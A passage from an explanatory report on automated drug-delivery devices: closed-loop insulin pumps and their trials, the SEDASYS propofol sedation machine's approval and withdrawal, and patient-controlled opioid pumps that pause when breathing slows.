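| 1 hour | 1.69 | 1.10 |
| 2 hours | 2.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 hours | 2.17 | 0.82 |

Subtracting insulin on board slows the overdose but does not prevent it. The pump gives about 4.9 units in all, instead of the 8.5 it would have given otherwise. Even 4.9 units could lower glucose by about 165 mg/dL, far too much for someone whose true level was normal all along.

Hydroxyurea, a medicine for some cancers and for sickle cell anemia, can cause this kind of error by making the sensor read higher than the true glucose. Tandem tells people who take it not to use Control-IQ, because the pump could deliver too much insulin and fail to warn of the resulting low glucose. The Abbott sensors recalled in 2025 had the opposite problem and read lower than the true glucose.

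The count covers only what the pump has delivered. If the wearer also injects insulin with a pen, the count leaves that insulin out and the pump may add more. If the tube under the skin has come loose, the pump counts insulin that never reached the body and gives too little.

### The OpenAPS design

People with diabetes built some of these systems themselves before manufacturers sold them. OpenAPS, a project that began in 2015, published a design and software that anyone could use to connect a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a small computer. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that each user must build their own system and that neither FDA nor any other agency regulates it. The original version adjusted background insulin and left meal doses to the user. Phone apps later replaced the small computer.

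Later versions of the OpenAPS algorithm can also give small doses automatically, paired with a cut in background insulin. Suppose the normal background rate is 1 unit an hour. The pump gives half a unit at once and sets the background rate to zero for the next 30 minutes. By the end of that time, the wearer has received the same amount as with no automatic dose. If glucose does not rise as forecast, or the phone loses contact with the pump, the wearer has received insulin early but no extra insulin. The cut must already be in place when contact is lost, because otherwise the wearer would keep receiving background insulin on top of the dose.

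This protection weakens when doses come close together. Six half-unit doses in 30 minutes add up to 3 units, and the pump would have to withhold three hours of background insulin to offset them, so the design still needs a limit on total insulin on board. The design also does not protect someone for whom even the normal background rate is too much, for example after hard exercise.

In the CREATE trial, researchers randomly assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes to an open-source automated system based on this algorithm or to an ordinary pump with a sensor. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the automated system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it, according to ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023). The difference between those changes is about three hours a day. Nobody in either group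 had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, and two people left the automated group because of connection problems, according to the trial's abstract, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). New Zealand's Health Research Council, not a pump manufacturer, supported the trial.

A smaller randomized trial gave similar results. Twenty adults used the open-source app AndroidAPS for four weeks. In *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) judged their glucose control similar to that of people on commercial systems, with no safety concerns. Neither trial separately tested pairing small doses with cuts to background insulin, so the support for that feature is mainly the arithmetic.

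### Severe lows and ketoacidosis in the trials

If letting a pump add insulin were as risky as the one-directional limit assumes, severe lows should have become more common in trials. They did not:

| Trial | Comparison | Time in range | Severe lows | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, 124 adolescents and adults | Before and after, 3 months | 60% to 67% (adolescents), 69% to 74% (adults) | None | None |
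| Control-IQ, 168 people aged 14 to 71 | Randomized against pump and sensor, 6 months | 61% to 71%, against 59% throughout | None | One, with Control-IQ |
| Control-IQ, 101 children aged 6 to 13 | Randomized against usual care with a sensor, 4 months | 53% to 67%, against 51% to 55% | None | None |
| CREATE, 97 children and adults | Randomized against pump and sensor, 24 weeks | 61% to 71%, against 58% to 55% | None | None |

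The one case of ketoacidosis followed a failure at the site where the tube enters the skin. Giving the pump more authority to add insulin does not help when the insulin cannot reach the body.

The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that randomized trials of other hybrid systems also found more time in range, by 6 to 28 percentage points. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven Control-IQ trials with 624 patients, found the largest gain overnight, about 18 points. The pump is not allowed to give correction doses overnight, so much of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the background flow of insulin, although glucose is also easier to control at night because patients aren't eating.

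The absence of severe lows is reassuring but does not rule out a rare harm. The two Control-IQ trials in the table followed 190 people on the system for a total of only about 82 person-years, so the true rate could still be as high as one severe low per 27 person-years. The trials tested each system as a whole, so they cannot show which of the 60% rule, the 6-unit limit and the hourly wait prevented the most harm.

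### How the authority widened

FDA based its 2019 decision on the 168-person trial, according to Muoio. Correction doses therefore entered the market on stronger evidence than automatic background insulin had. Innolitics (2020), a database of FDA device records, shows that when the agency extended Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13 in June 2020, it required Tandem to expand a study of patients already using the product. The risks and benefits in that age group were still uncertain. For another clearance in May 2025, Tandem compared rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis in its own study with past rates in a patient registry (Innolitics, 2025). A registry can include enough patients to measure rare events, but they may differ from trial volunteers in age, income or skill with a pump.

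In February 2025, FDA cleared the current version, Control-IQ+, for adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make some insulin but respond poorly to it. A trial randomly assigned 319 people to the system or to continued injections, and both groups used a glucose sensor. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) reports that the system lowered long-term glucose without increasing episodes of low glucose. FDA's 2025 clearance summary states that the algorithm's design did not change. The evidence therefore justified giving the system the same authority over a new group of patients, without having to justify more aggressive dosing.

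One limit did rise, the ceiling on the background rate that the wearer programs. In Tandem's 2022 guide, it was 3 units an hour while Control-IQ was on, and the pump kept to that ceiling when it lost the sensor signal. FDA's 2025 summary lists 15 units an hour for both Control-IQ+ and the version before it, so the increase came before the clearance for type 2 diabetes. The higher ceiling helps people who need large amounts of insulin, since 3 units an hour supplies only 72 units a day. It also makes programming mistakes more dangerous, because the 3-unit ceiling no longer protects a wearer who enters 10 units an hour instead of 1.0.

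FDA extended clearance of Control-IQ+ to pregnant women with type 1 diabetes in April 2026, after a randomized trial of 91 women in Canada and Australia. The trial's measure of success was time with glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL, according to FDA's 2026 clearance summary. In normal mode, however, the algorithm targets 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, so part of the safer range for pregnancy lies below its target. The sleep setting, which targets 112.5 to 120 mg/dL, fits the pregnancy goal better, and wearers can schedule it at other times of day, according to the position statement on exercise.

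### When a pump requires too much confirmation

The 670G had a good safety record, but many people stopped using its automatic mode. The pump could leave that mode when the sensor seemed unreliable or when insulin delivery had stayed at its upper or lower limit for too long. The wearer then had to enter a fingerstick reading to restore automation. These checks are sensible. For example, a pump that has run at its maximum for hours without lowering glucose may have a blocked tube or a faulty sensor.

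In a study of children and young adults, about half were still using automatic mode after six months, and 30% had stopped using the system altogether. The lead researcher, Cari Berget, blamed the "perceived high workload" (Healio, *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes*, 2020). In another study, nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped, mainly because they had trouble meeting the system's technical demands (Endocrine Society, *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use*, 2019). A one-year study of children and adults found that alarms and sensor calibration were a major concern for patients (Lal, Basina and colleagues, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, 2019).

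The limbic reported that among 276 users of the 670G, people aged 60 or over spent 85% of their time in automatic mode and kept that up for a year. Those under 18 spent 71% of their time in it, and their use declined. Time in range was 74% in the older group and 61% in the younger. People who manage their diabetes carefully probably also answer more prompts, so the difference in use cannot explain the whole difference in glucose. Still, the group that used automation less was the one with the most to gain from it.

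These studies were not randomized and cannot separate the burden of confirmation from the nuisance of an awkward sensor. A randomized comparison of the 670G with Medtronic's next algorithm comes closer to separating them. The newer system gave automatic corrections and produced fewer alerts. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that adolescents and young adults spent more time in range with it and no more time with low glucose. The added insulin authority may explain much of the gain, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the alerts. It does show that a system can require less of its users and add more insulin without increasing time with low glucose.

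A confirmation step therefore has a drawback that would not show up in the trial of a single dose. A wearer who turns automation off because of the prompts loses its protection all day, including when no check was necessary. Later designs keep more of the automation running while they alert the user. When glucose stays above 200 despite extra insulin, Control-IQ alerts the wearer to check the tube and the skin site but keeps adjusting insulin. The Omnipod 5 also stays in automated mode after a long period at maximum delivery.

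The systems differ most in their fallback mode, which is what they do when automatic control can no longer continue normally. ADCES compares them:

| System | What it may add automatically | What it does without sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| twiist | Background insulin | Returns to the programmed background rate within 30 minutes |
| Omnipod 5 | Background insulin | Delivers a background rate set by the algorithm, without adjusting it |
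| Control-IQ | Background insulin, and corrections at most hourly | Returns to the programmed background rate after 20 minutes |
| MiniMed 780G | Background insulin, and corrections as often as every five minutes | Delivers a fixed background rate, then leaves automatic mode unless the user enters a fingerstick reading |
| iLet | Background insulin, corrections as often as every five minutes, and the insulin for announced meals | Works from fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then stops insulin |

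The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, gives its algorithm the most authority of the five. The wearer enters body weight at the start and then reports only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for them. The algorithm chooses every dose, and the wearer cannot request one directly. This removes the risk that a person will add too much insulin on top of an automatic dose, but leaves the wearer no programmed rate to return to. After 72 hours without a sensor, the wearer needs another supply of insulin, because a long stop in insulin delivery is not the safer state.

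### Making meal announcements optional

Meals are the hardest case for an automatic pump because glucose can rise quickly after eating, while injected insulin acts slowly. A pump that responds only once glucose rises starts late, and if it compensates with a large dose, that dose may still be lowering glucose after the food has been absorbed. If the user announces the meal in advance, the pump can start delivering insulin before the meal.

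Diabeloop, a French company, introduced optional announcements in Europe in early 2025. Its newer system, DBLG2, received FDA clearance in December 2025 for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. Diabeloop (2026) calls it the first system with optional announcements to be cleared in both the US and Europe. The evidence for the cost of dropping announcements comes from the company's studies and from an early trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm:

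| Study | Time in range with announcements | Time in range without |
|---|---|---|
| Diabeloop software, randomized trial in 49 adolescents | Not stated | 5.9 points lower |
| DBLG1, records of 2,335 adults | 72.5% in people announcing three or more meals a day | 67% in people announcing less than one |
| Vivera, 24 adults | 82.3% | 73.8% |

The DBLG1 difference of 5.5 points amounts to about 80 minutes a day. The people compared chose their own habits, and those who rarely announce meals may also differ in diet, age or skill. The randomized trial in adolescents is better evidence, and it found a loss of about the same size. Diabeloop describes that result as statistically "non-inferior", which means the loss stayed within a margin the researchers had judged acceptable. Time in range was still almost 14 points higher than with the adolescents' usual treatment.

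That second comparison is the strongest argument for optional announcements. People who already announce every meal would probably lose some glucose control by stopping, but those who often forget, or who have given up on carbohydrate counting, may do better with a pump that can handle unannounced meals. Diabeloop reports that low glucose did not increase when people skipped announcements, but that results varied considerably between individuals.

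In Europe, the British company CamDiab announced approval of its own algorithm on January 8, 2026. Williams (2026), in *Approval granted for world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, reported that users would not need to count carbohydrates or take insulin before meals. The product, CamAPS Liberty, is an optional mode in an existing phone app that controls a pump. In *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, the industry newsletter Close Concerns asked the companies which safeguards apply if something fails, and whether anything returns the user to manual mode. These questions matter more for a fully closed loop because its user may be out of practice at calculating doses.

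An earlier CamDiab system was "fully closed loop" in the sense that users did not have to act, but they could still intervene. In the CLEAR trial, 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes used it for eight weeks without announcing any meals, and used their normal pump and a sensor for another eight. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* reports that, while using the CamDiab system, they could change the glucose target and temporarily raise or lower insulin delivery. The researchers also trained them to use a dose calculator for safety.

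All 24 participants in the Vivera trial went through three three-week phases, announcing every meal in the first, none in the second, and as many as they liked in the third. Time in range was 76.7% in the third phase. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout, and nobody had a serious adverse event related to the device, according to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Not announcing meals lowered time in range by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day, without adding lows. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, and the participants already had excellent control, spending about 83% of their time in range before the trial. People who struggle with their diabetes may respond differently.

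Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, has tested a fully closed loop in 24 people with type 2 diabetes. With the final version of the algorithm and no meal doses, their glucose was in range 68% of the time on average, which MedTech Dive describes as a 24% improvement over injections. Their median time below range was 0.14%, and nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. Insulet planned a larger trial for 2026 and an application to the FDA in 2027. People with type 2 diabetes are a sensible group to start with, since many still make some insulin, but success with them would not show that the same algorithm is safe in type 1.

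Developers have not all meant the same thing by "fully closed loop". Insulet's definition also excludes any settings from a clinician. In October 2026, the charity Breakthrough T1D published a consensus standard for type 1 diabetes. As Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains, a system must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity and must keep glucose below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. The standard then sets three classes by time in tight range, between 70 and 140 mg/dL:

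| Class | Required time in tight range |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 2 | More than 70% |
| 1 | More than 90% |

Subclass 1a also requires that glucose never fall below 54 mg/dL in a 30-minute exercise test. The Class 3 threshold corresponds to roughly 70% of time in the ordinary range. By that rough conversion, Vivera without announcements would meet the glucose requirement, but the DBLG1 users who rarely announced meals would fall just short.

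To meet the standard, trials must report more than glucose results. They must enroll a representative range of people and show that those with high diabetes distress or poor quality of life improve, without making others worse. These requirements are partly a safeguard against testing a system only on highly engaged volunteers who eat little carbohydrate. They also mean that researchers should measure the work of supervising a pump as a harm, alongside high and low glucose.

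## SEDASYS, a sedation machine that could lower the dose but not raise it

SEDASYS was a machine that sedated adults with propofol while a doctor used a flexible camera to examine the large bowel (colonoscopy) or the esophagus and stomach (upper endoscopy). Unlike insulin pumps, which run day and night, mostly with no clinician nearby, it ran for a few minutes at a time in a procedure room, with a doctor and a nurse beside the patient. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, made it. The FDA approved it in 2013, and the company stopped selling it in 2016.

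SEDASYS had a nearly pure one-directional limit, since it could lower the dose on its own but left every increase to a person. *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, by Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, describes an early version that could not start a rate increase or an extra dose "at any time". Researchers have built other anesthesia machines that both raise and lower the dose.

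### Why endoscopy teams wanted it

Propofol acts and wears off quickly, which suits a short examination. But its US label restricted its use to people trained in general anesthesia who were not also performing the procedure. Gastroenterologists petitioned FDA to remove that wording, and anesthesiologists testified at the hearing, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA testifies before FDA on safe use of propofol* (2005). FDA kept the restriction. The usual alternative was for a nurse to give midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid.

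Ethicon designed SEDASYS so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give propofol without an anesthesiologist. That would cut the cost of sedation from about $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016).

The team had to keep the patient at minimal or moderate sedation, in which the patient still responds to a voice or a light shake. In deep sedation, the patient responds only to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. Under general anesthesia, the patient does not respond even to that and may be unable to keep their own airway open.

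### One procedure, step by step

Suppose an 80 kg patient is having a colonoscopy. A nurse attaches sensors for heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation (the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen) and exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows whether the patient is breathing. The team then gives a dose of the opioid fentanyl. Egan explains in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that the machine's propofol doses assume the patient has received fentanyl, because the two drugs strengthen each other.

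The clinician then enters a propofol rate. According to FDA's safety summary for the machine, the first setting cannot exceed 75 micrograms per kg per minute, or 6 mg a minute for this patient. The machine uses the rate and the patient's weight to calculate a loading dose, a larger initial amount that brings on the effect sooner. It delivers that dose over three minutes and then continues at the rate the clinician entered.

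During the procedure, the machine plays an audio request and vibrates a handset, which the patient squeezes in reply. How well the patient responds determines how far the clinician may raise the rate. If the patient is deaf or has severe arthritis, a clinician can judge their responsiveness and answer for them.

A clinician who wants to deepen the sedation can raise the rate, but must wait three minutes between increases. For brief discomfort, the clinician can also press a button that gives an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kg. For this patient, that is 20 mg, delivered in about 16 seconds. The button then locks for 90 seconds.

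If the patient's oxygen saturation falls, the machine responds in stages:

| Oxygen saturation | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 96% or above | Oxygen at 2 liters a minute, unless the clinician has set a higher flow |
| Below 96% | Oxygen rises to 8 liters a minute |
| 92% | Yellow alarm: propofol stops, then resumes at a lower rate once the reading recovers |
| 88% or below | Oxygen rises to 12 liters a minute |
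| 85% or below | Red alarm: propofol stops until a clinician restarts it |

Slow breathing also triggers a yellow alarm, and a long pause in breathing triggers a red one. The version that Pambianco and colleagues tested also prompted the patient to take a deep breath.

The machine could increase one treatment, oxygen, by itself, because more oxygen was safer for a sedated patient during a short examination. It would not deliver propofol unless oxygen was available.

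Restarting propofol after a yellow alarm also raises the dose from zero, and SEDASYS did this without confirmation. An insulin pump similarly returns to its programmed background rate after a stop. SEDASYS resumed more cautiously, at a rate below the one the clinician had chosen.

Only the machine was barred from raising the dose. Clinicians could still press the extra-dose button during either kind of alarm. If the patient had stopped breathing or had low oxygen, the machine displayed a warning but still delivered the dose. The only firm limit on extra doses was the 90-second wait between them, and a dose every 90 seconds would add about 167 micrograms per kg per minute, more than twice the cap on the starting rate. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies with SEDASYS, and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol.

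### Alarms that left the drug alone

SEDASYS also sounded red alarms for high or low blood pressure, a fast or slow heart rate, fast breathing and high exhaled carbon dioxide, but it did not change the propofol infusion in response. According to FDA's summary, these signs do not correlate strongly with oversedation, so the clinician had to examine the patient and decide whether to stop the drug.

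The summary's example is low blood pressure. Propofol can lower blood pressure, so a fall may mean that the patient has had too much. But stretching of the bowel can also cause a fall by setting off a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and widens the blood vessels. Reducing the propofol would not treat that reflex, and it might leave the patient awake and in more discomfort. High blood pressure and a fast heart rate are even less suitable as triggers for lowering the dose, because they may be a stress response to too little of the drug.

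The inequality in the first section leads to the same rule. Low blood pressure is less likely than a pause in breathing to be caused by too much propofol (a smaller *p*), and mistakenly stopping the drug may do more harm (a larger *C*). A clinician is also beside the patient, so the chance of a timely answer, *r*, is high. All three favor asking a person. The designers therefore had to decide which direction was safer separately for each warning sign.

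Leaving the drug running is risky if the clinician is slow to act. In the main trial, 8 of 358 colonoscopy patients sedated with SEDASYS had low blood pressure, compared with 5 of 363 who received the usual drugs. The episodes lasted 3.5 to 11 minutes with SEDASYS and 1.3 to 5.6 minutes without it. There were too few cases to show that the machine did worse, and even if the difference is real, propofol itself could explain it.

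### The 1,000-patient trial

The main evidence for SEDASYS came from a randomized trial at eight centers in 2007. The researchers assigned 496 patients to SEDASYS and 504 to usual care, midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction. Everyone involved knew which treatment each patient was getting. According to NEJM's summary, the trial was industry-funded.

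The main measure was an oxygen-shortfall score, which combined how far saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. Only episodes longer than 15 seconds counted. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100.

| Outcome | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen-shortfall score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
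| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with a pause in breathing over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

The difference in scores for colonoscopy is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the difference for upper endoscopy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.315). The FDA relied mainly on the colonoscopy results because sedation lasts longer in that procedure and problems are more likely to appear.

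Much of the gap in colonoscopy scores came from two centers. They had about a fifth of the patients who received the usual drugs, but FDA's figures imply that those patients accounted for about 82% of that group's total score. Without the two centers, the averages would be about 1.8 with SEDASYS and 22.5 with the usual drugs. SEDASYS would still have the advantage, as FDA's reanalysis also found, but the gap would be smaller.

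Pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups, possibly because SEDASYS stopped propofol only after a warning sign appeared, and the drug already in the patient's blood kept acting. An automatic stop may therefore shorten a pause in breathing without preventing it.

The trial cannot show how much the one-directional limit contributed, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. They received different drugs. SEDASYS also had its own monitors and alarms, including the handset, and caps on dosing. Patients in the other group received at least 2 liters of oxygen a minute, the same as the machine's default, but only SEDASYS raised the flow automatically when saturation fell. Extra oxygen may explain why fewer SEDASYS patients had low oxygen even though just as many temporarily stopped breathing, since saturation takes longer to drop when the lungs hold more oxygen.

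The SEDASYS trial tested whether the whole system was better than the sedation that endoscopy teams were already giving. Unlike PROLOG and several other insulin pump trials, it did not compare the same equipment with the automatic stop on and off.

Pambianco and colleagues had earlier studied the machine's automatic actions more directly. Endoscopy teams used SEDASYS on 48 patients, and anesthesiologists then reviewed more than 21,000 of its decisions. They agreed with every one that mattered clinically. This supports the rules the machine followed, but the study, which Ethicon sponsored, had no comparison group and so cannot show that the rules improved outcomes.

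### Refusal and approval

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions. But the agency refused approval in February 2010 and formally denied it that October, according to *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), an FDA notice about the company's appeal.

FDA's main concern was that some patients became more deeply sedated than intended. This happened to 12 patients with SEDASYS (2.4%) and 5 with the usual drugs (1.0%). If the two methods were equally risky, chance would produce a split at least this unfavorable to SEDASYS about 7% of the time, so the difference suggests a higher risk but doesn't prove it. Five of the SEDASYS patients reached general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group. FDA called the pattern a "serious safety signal" and wanted only people trained in general anesthesia to use the machine.

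Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anesthesia were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or had low oxygen. It also cited the better oxygen-shortfall score and the machine's built-in safeguards.

The company's reply is reassuring about harm but points to a gap in those safeguards. SEDASYS stopped propofol when breathing or oxygen became abnormal, so a patient who was unresponsive but still breathing well might trigger neither alarm. According to FDA's description, the handset test limited increases in the rate, but failing it did not stop the drug. Because the machine could not raise the dose by itself, the excess sedation must have come from the rates and extra doses that clinicians chose, or from the loading doses that the machine calculated from those rates.

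FDA also wanted a comparison group in which people trained in general anesthesia gave propofol without the machine. A post on The Health Care Blog similarly argued that doctors' satisfaction and patients' fast recovery reflected propofol's advantages over midazolam. Ethicon answered that it had compared SEDASYS with the treatment it would replace. Johnson & Johnson also complained that FDA had asked for anesthesiologists in the control group only after rejecting the device, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*.

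Ethicon's comparison was reasonable for patients who would otherwise have received midazolam. But the company was asking FDA to let a trained nurse with the machine give propofol in place of an anesthesiologist, and the comparison could not show that this was an adequate substitute.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, that there was too little safety data, that the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements had limitations, and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last objection was strong, even though anesthesiologists stood to lose income if the machine succeeded. Stopping propofol does not open a blocked airway, and someone with the right skills may have to open it before the drug wears off.

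Ethicon's answer was to train the endoscopy teams. It argued that the trial had shown the training to be adequate, because the investigators had been trained the same way beforehand. FDA replied that nobody had tested the training program in a study of patient outcomes.

The company dropped its appeal in late 2011 after FDA agreed to review the denial, according to FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011). FDA approved SEDASYS on May 3, 2013, for patients who were healthy or had only mild illness. It required training, for which an independent society of anesthesia specialists had developed a program, and it required an anesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available. It also said that the person managing the sedation must not take part in the procedure.

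The FDA planned to reconsider the on-site requirement after two further studies. One would follow 866 patients and record how staff responded to every low-oxygen alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the requirement in place. The other would follow 7,430 patients and aim to show, with 99% confidence, that an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient in no more than 1 in 1,000 procedures. Both studies focused on whether people could handle situations where stopping the drug was not enough.

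### A year in use and the end of sales

Virginia Mason in Seattle was the first US medical center to use SEDASYS routinely. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reports on 2,677 colonoscopies there between September 2014 and August 2015. Two patients needed mask ventilation, and none had a serious adverse event related to sedation. Average recovery time was 31 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for earlier patients given midazolam and fentanyl. Doctors completed about 99% of the colonoscopies in both groups.

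These results are encouraging, but several of the investigators had worked as consultants for SEDASYS. With no serious events in 2,677 procedures, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 900. The machine could withhold propofol and supply oxygen, but it could not ventilate the two patients who needed a mask, so it still required skilled staff.

In May 2015, Ethicon began a recall in the FDA's most serious class because of damaged plastic in the control unit, rather than a dosing error. The damage came from some disinfectants that the instructions did not recommend, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. By the middle of that year, only four hospitals were using the machine, Gizmodo Australia reported.

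Johnson & Johnson announced the end of sales in March 2016. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on its other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Poor sales clearly contributed to the decision, though it was also part of a wider restructuring of the company's device business.

Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, give three reasons why the machine did not catch on. It could lower the dose but not raise it, and its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units. FDA had also approved it only for sedation up to a moderate level, which left both patients and doctors dissatisfied.

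The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of failed innovations, also attributes SEDASYS's failure partly to the rule that it could not raise the dose. The other causes it lists are opposition from anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for. It describes the dose limit as a safety measure added to win approval, but Pambianco and colleagues had already described the limit in 2008, before the FDA's first decision, so it was not a late concession to the agency.

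The slow schedule was a handicap. In the study by Pambianco and colleagues, an upper endoscopy took about two and a half minutes on average, less than the three minutes SEDASYS needed to deliver the loading dose. Colonoscopies took roughly 9 to 12 minutes, which left time for only a few rate increases with a three-minute wait between them. The limits on rate caused these delays, so a machine that could raise the dose by itself would have had the same delays if it had followed the same schedule.

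Limiting the machine to moderate sedation also made it less useful. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even increase costs.

The machine's inability to raise the dose on its own probably mattered less to sales than either account suggests. A clinician could raise the dose at the controls, and the FDA already required someone in the room whose only job was to manage the sedation. The requirement for an anesthesia professional on site was a bigger obstacle, because hospitals were supposed to save money by doing without one. A hospital with anesthesia staff on site could still use them for other patients, but a clinic without any would have had to hire someone.

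Neither of the two studies that might have removed that requirement did so. FDA's database lists both as terminated, and Scott Laboratories now holds the approval.

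## Opioid pumps that pause when breathing slows

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button that makes a pump inject a small dose of morphine or another opioid into a vein. This is called patient-controlled analgesia (PCA). Some PCA pumps can pause automatically when a monitor shows that the patient's breathing has slowed.

A doctor and a nurse were in the room when SEDASYS stopped propofol, but a patient with a PCA pump is often alone on an ordinary ward. *Prediction of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression on Inpatient Wards Using Continuous Capnography* (Khanna, Bergese and colleagues, 2020) reports on patients at 16 sites where staff normally checked vital signs only every four to eight hours.

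### The button as a safeguard

Staff program the pump with a dose size, a lockout time during which further presses do nothing, and a maximum total dose for a set period, such as an hour. *PCA by Proxy*, a 2005 safety advisory from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, describes a 72-year-old woman who could receive 1 mg of morphine every 10 minutes after cancer surgery, up to 6 mg an hour.

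A patient can overdose within those limits, which allow 144 mg in a day. In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020), 19 women recovering from gynecological surgery used an average of 12.5 mg in the first 24 hours. The lockout is also so short that a patient can receive three doses before the first has fully acted.

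The button makes up for much of this. Each dose needs a press from the person it could harm, and a patient who has had too much opioid becomes drowsy and stops pressing. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, PCA used as intended carries less risk of oversedation than larger, less frequent doses from a nurse.

This protection is incomplete even when only the patient presses the button. If a patient takes three doses in 20 minutes and then falls asleep, most of the drug's effect is still to come. Some prescriptions also include a continuous background flow, which requires no press. But *Capnography Monitoring Enhances Safety of Postoperative Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (McCarter et al., 2008) describes nine patients whose breathing slowed dangerously, and seven of them had no background flow. There was also no evidence that anyone else had pressed the button for those seven.

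### Pressing by proxy

The pump's button stops protecting the patient when someone else presses it. A 72-year-old woman could not say whether she was in pain, and nurses pressed the button for her repeatedly over 48 hours, even though her blood pressure was very low and her breathing was shallow. Her heart and breathing stopped. She suffered brain damage and died several months later without regaining consciousness.

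In another case from the advisory, a doctor found a patient's boyfriend pressing the button. The patient's oxygen saturation had fallen to 40%. Frank Overdyk, an anesthesiologist, came across such cases as an expert witness for hospitals. In *PCA Presents Serious Risks* (2005), he describes a healthy 26-year-old soccer player who had knee surgery. His mother wanted him to rest, so she pressed the button repeatedly while he slept. He stopped breathing and was left with a brain injury.

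The US Pharmacopeia's error databases held 15 reports of someone other than the patient pressing the pump's button. Family members pressed it in 12 cases, a nurse in two and a pharmacist in one. These are a tiny share of the 6,069 patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) errors reported to the same organization, according to *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005). The true number is probably much higher, because a relative who presses the button without causing obvious harm is unlikely to report it.

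Hospitals sometimes authorize a nurse or parent to press the pump's button for a child who is too young to do it. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites a review of 10,079 such children. Thirty-nine, about one in 260, needed resuscitation and naloxone, and none died. Pressing for someone else can therefore be reasonably safe, but that person has to judge how sedated the patient is, which a patient who controlled the button would show by not pressing it.

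### How the automatic pause works

The Alaris PCA pump can pause in response to either of two monitors. One is an oximeter, which measures oxygen saturation. The other is a capnograph, which samples exhaled carbon dioxide through a small tube at the nose and counts breaths. LSUHSC's *Alaris® PCA module*, a training course for nurses, explains that the hospital sets default limits and staff can adjust them for each patient. BD's *PCA Pause Protocol and Alaris™ EtCO₂ Module alarm settings* (2020), from the pump's manufacturer, gives two examples, in breaths per minute:

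| Setting | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-breathing alarm | 7 | 7 |
| Pump pauses | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest pause level the hospital allows | 4 | 5 |

Because the alarm level must be higher than the pause level, a nurse may be able to act before the pump pauses. In the first example, the nurse could change the pause level to 4 or 6 but not to 3. This minimum is a weaker limit than it appears because, according to LSUHSC, staff can also switch the pause off entirely while monitoring continues.

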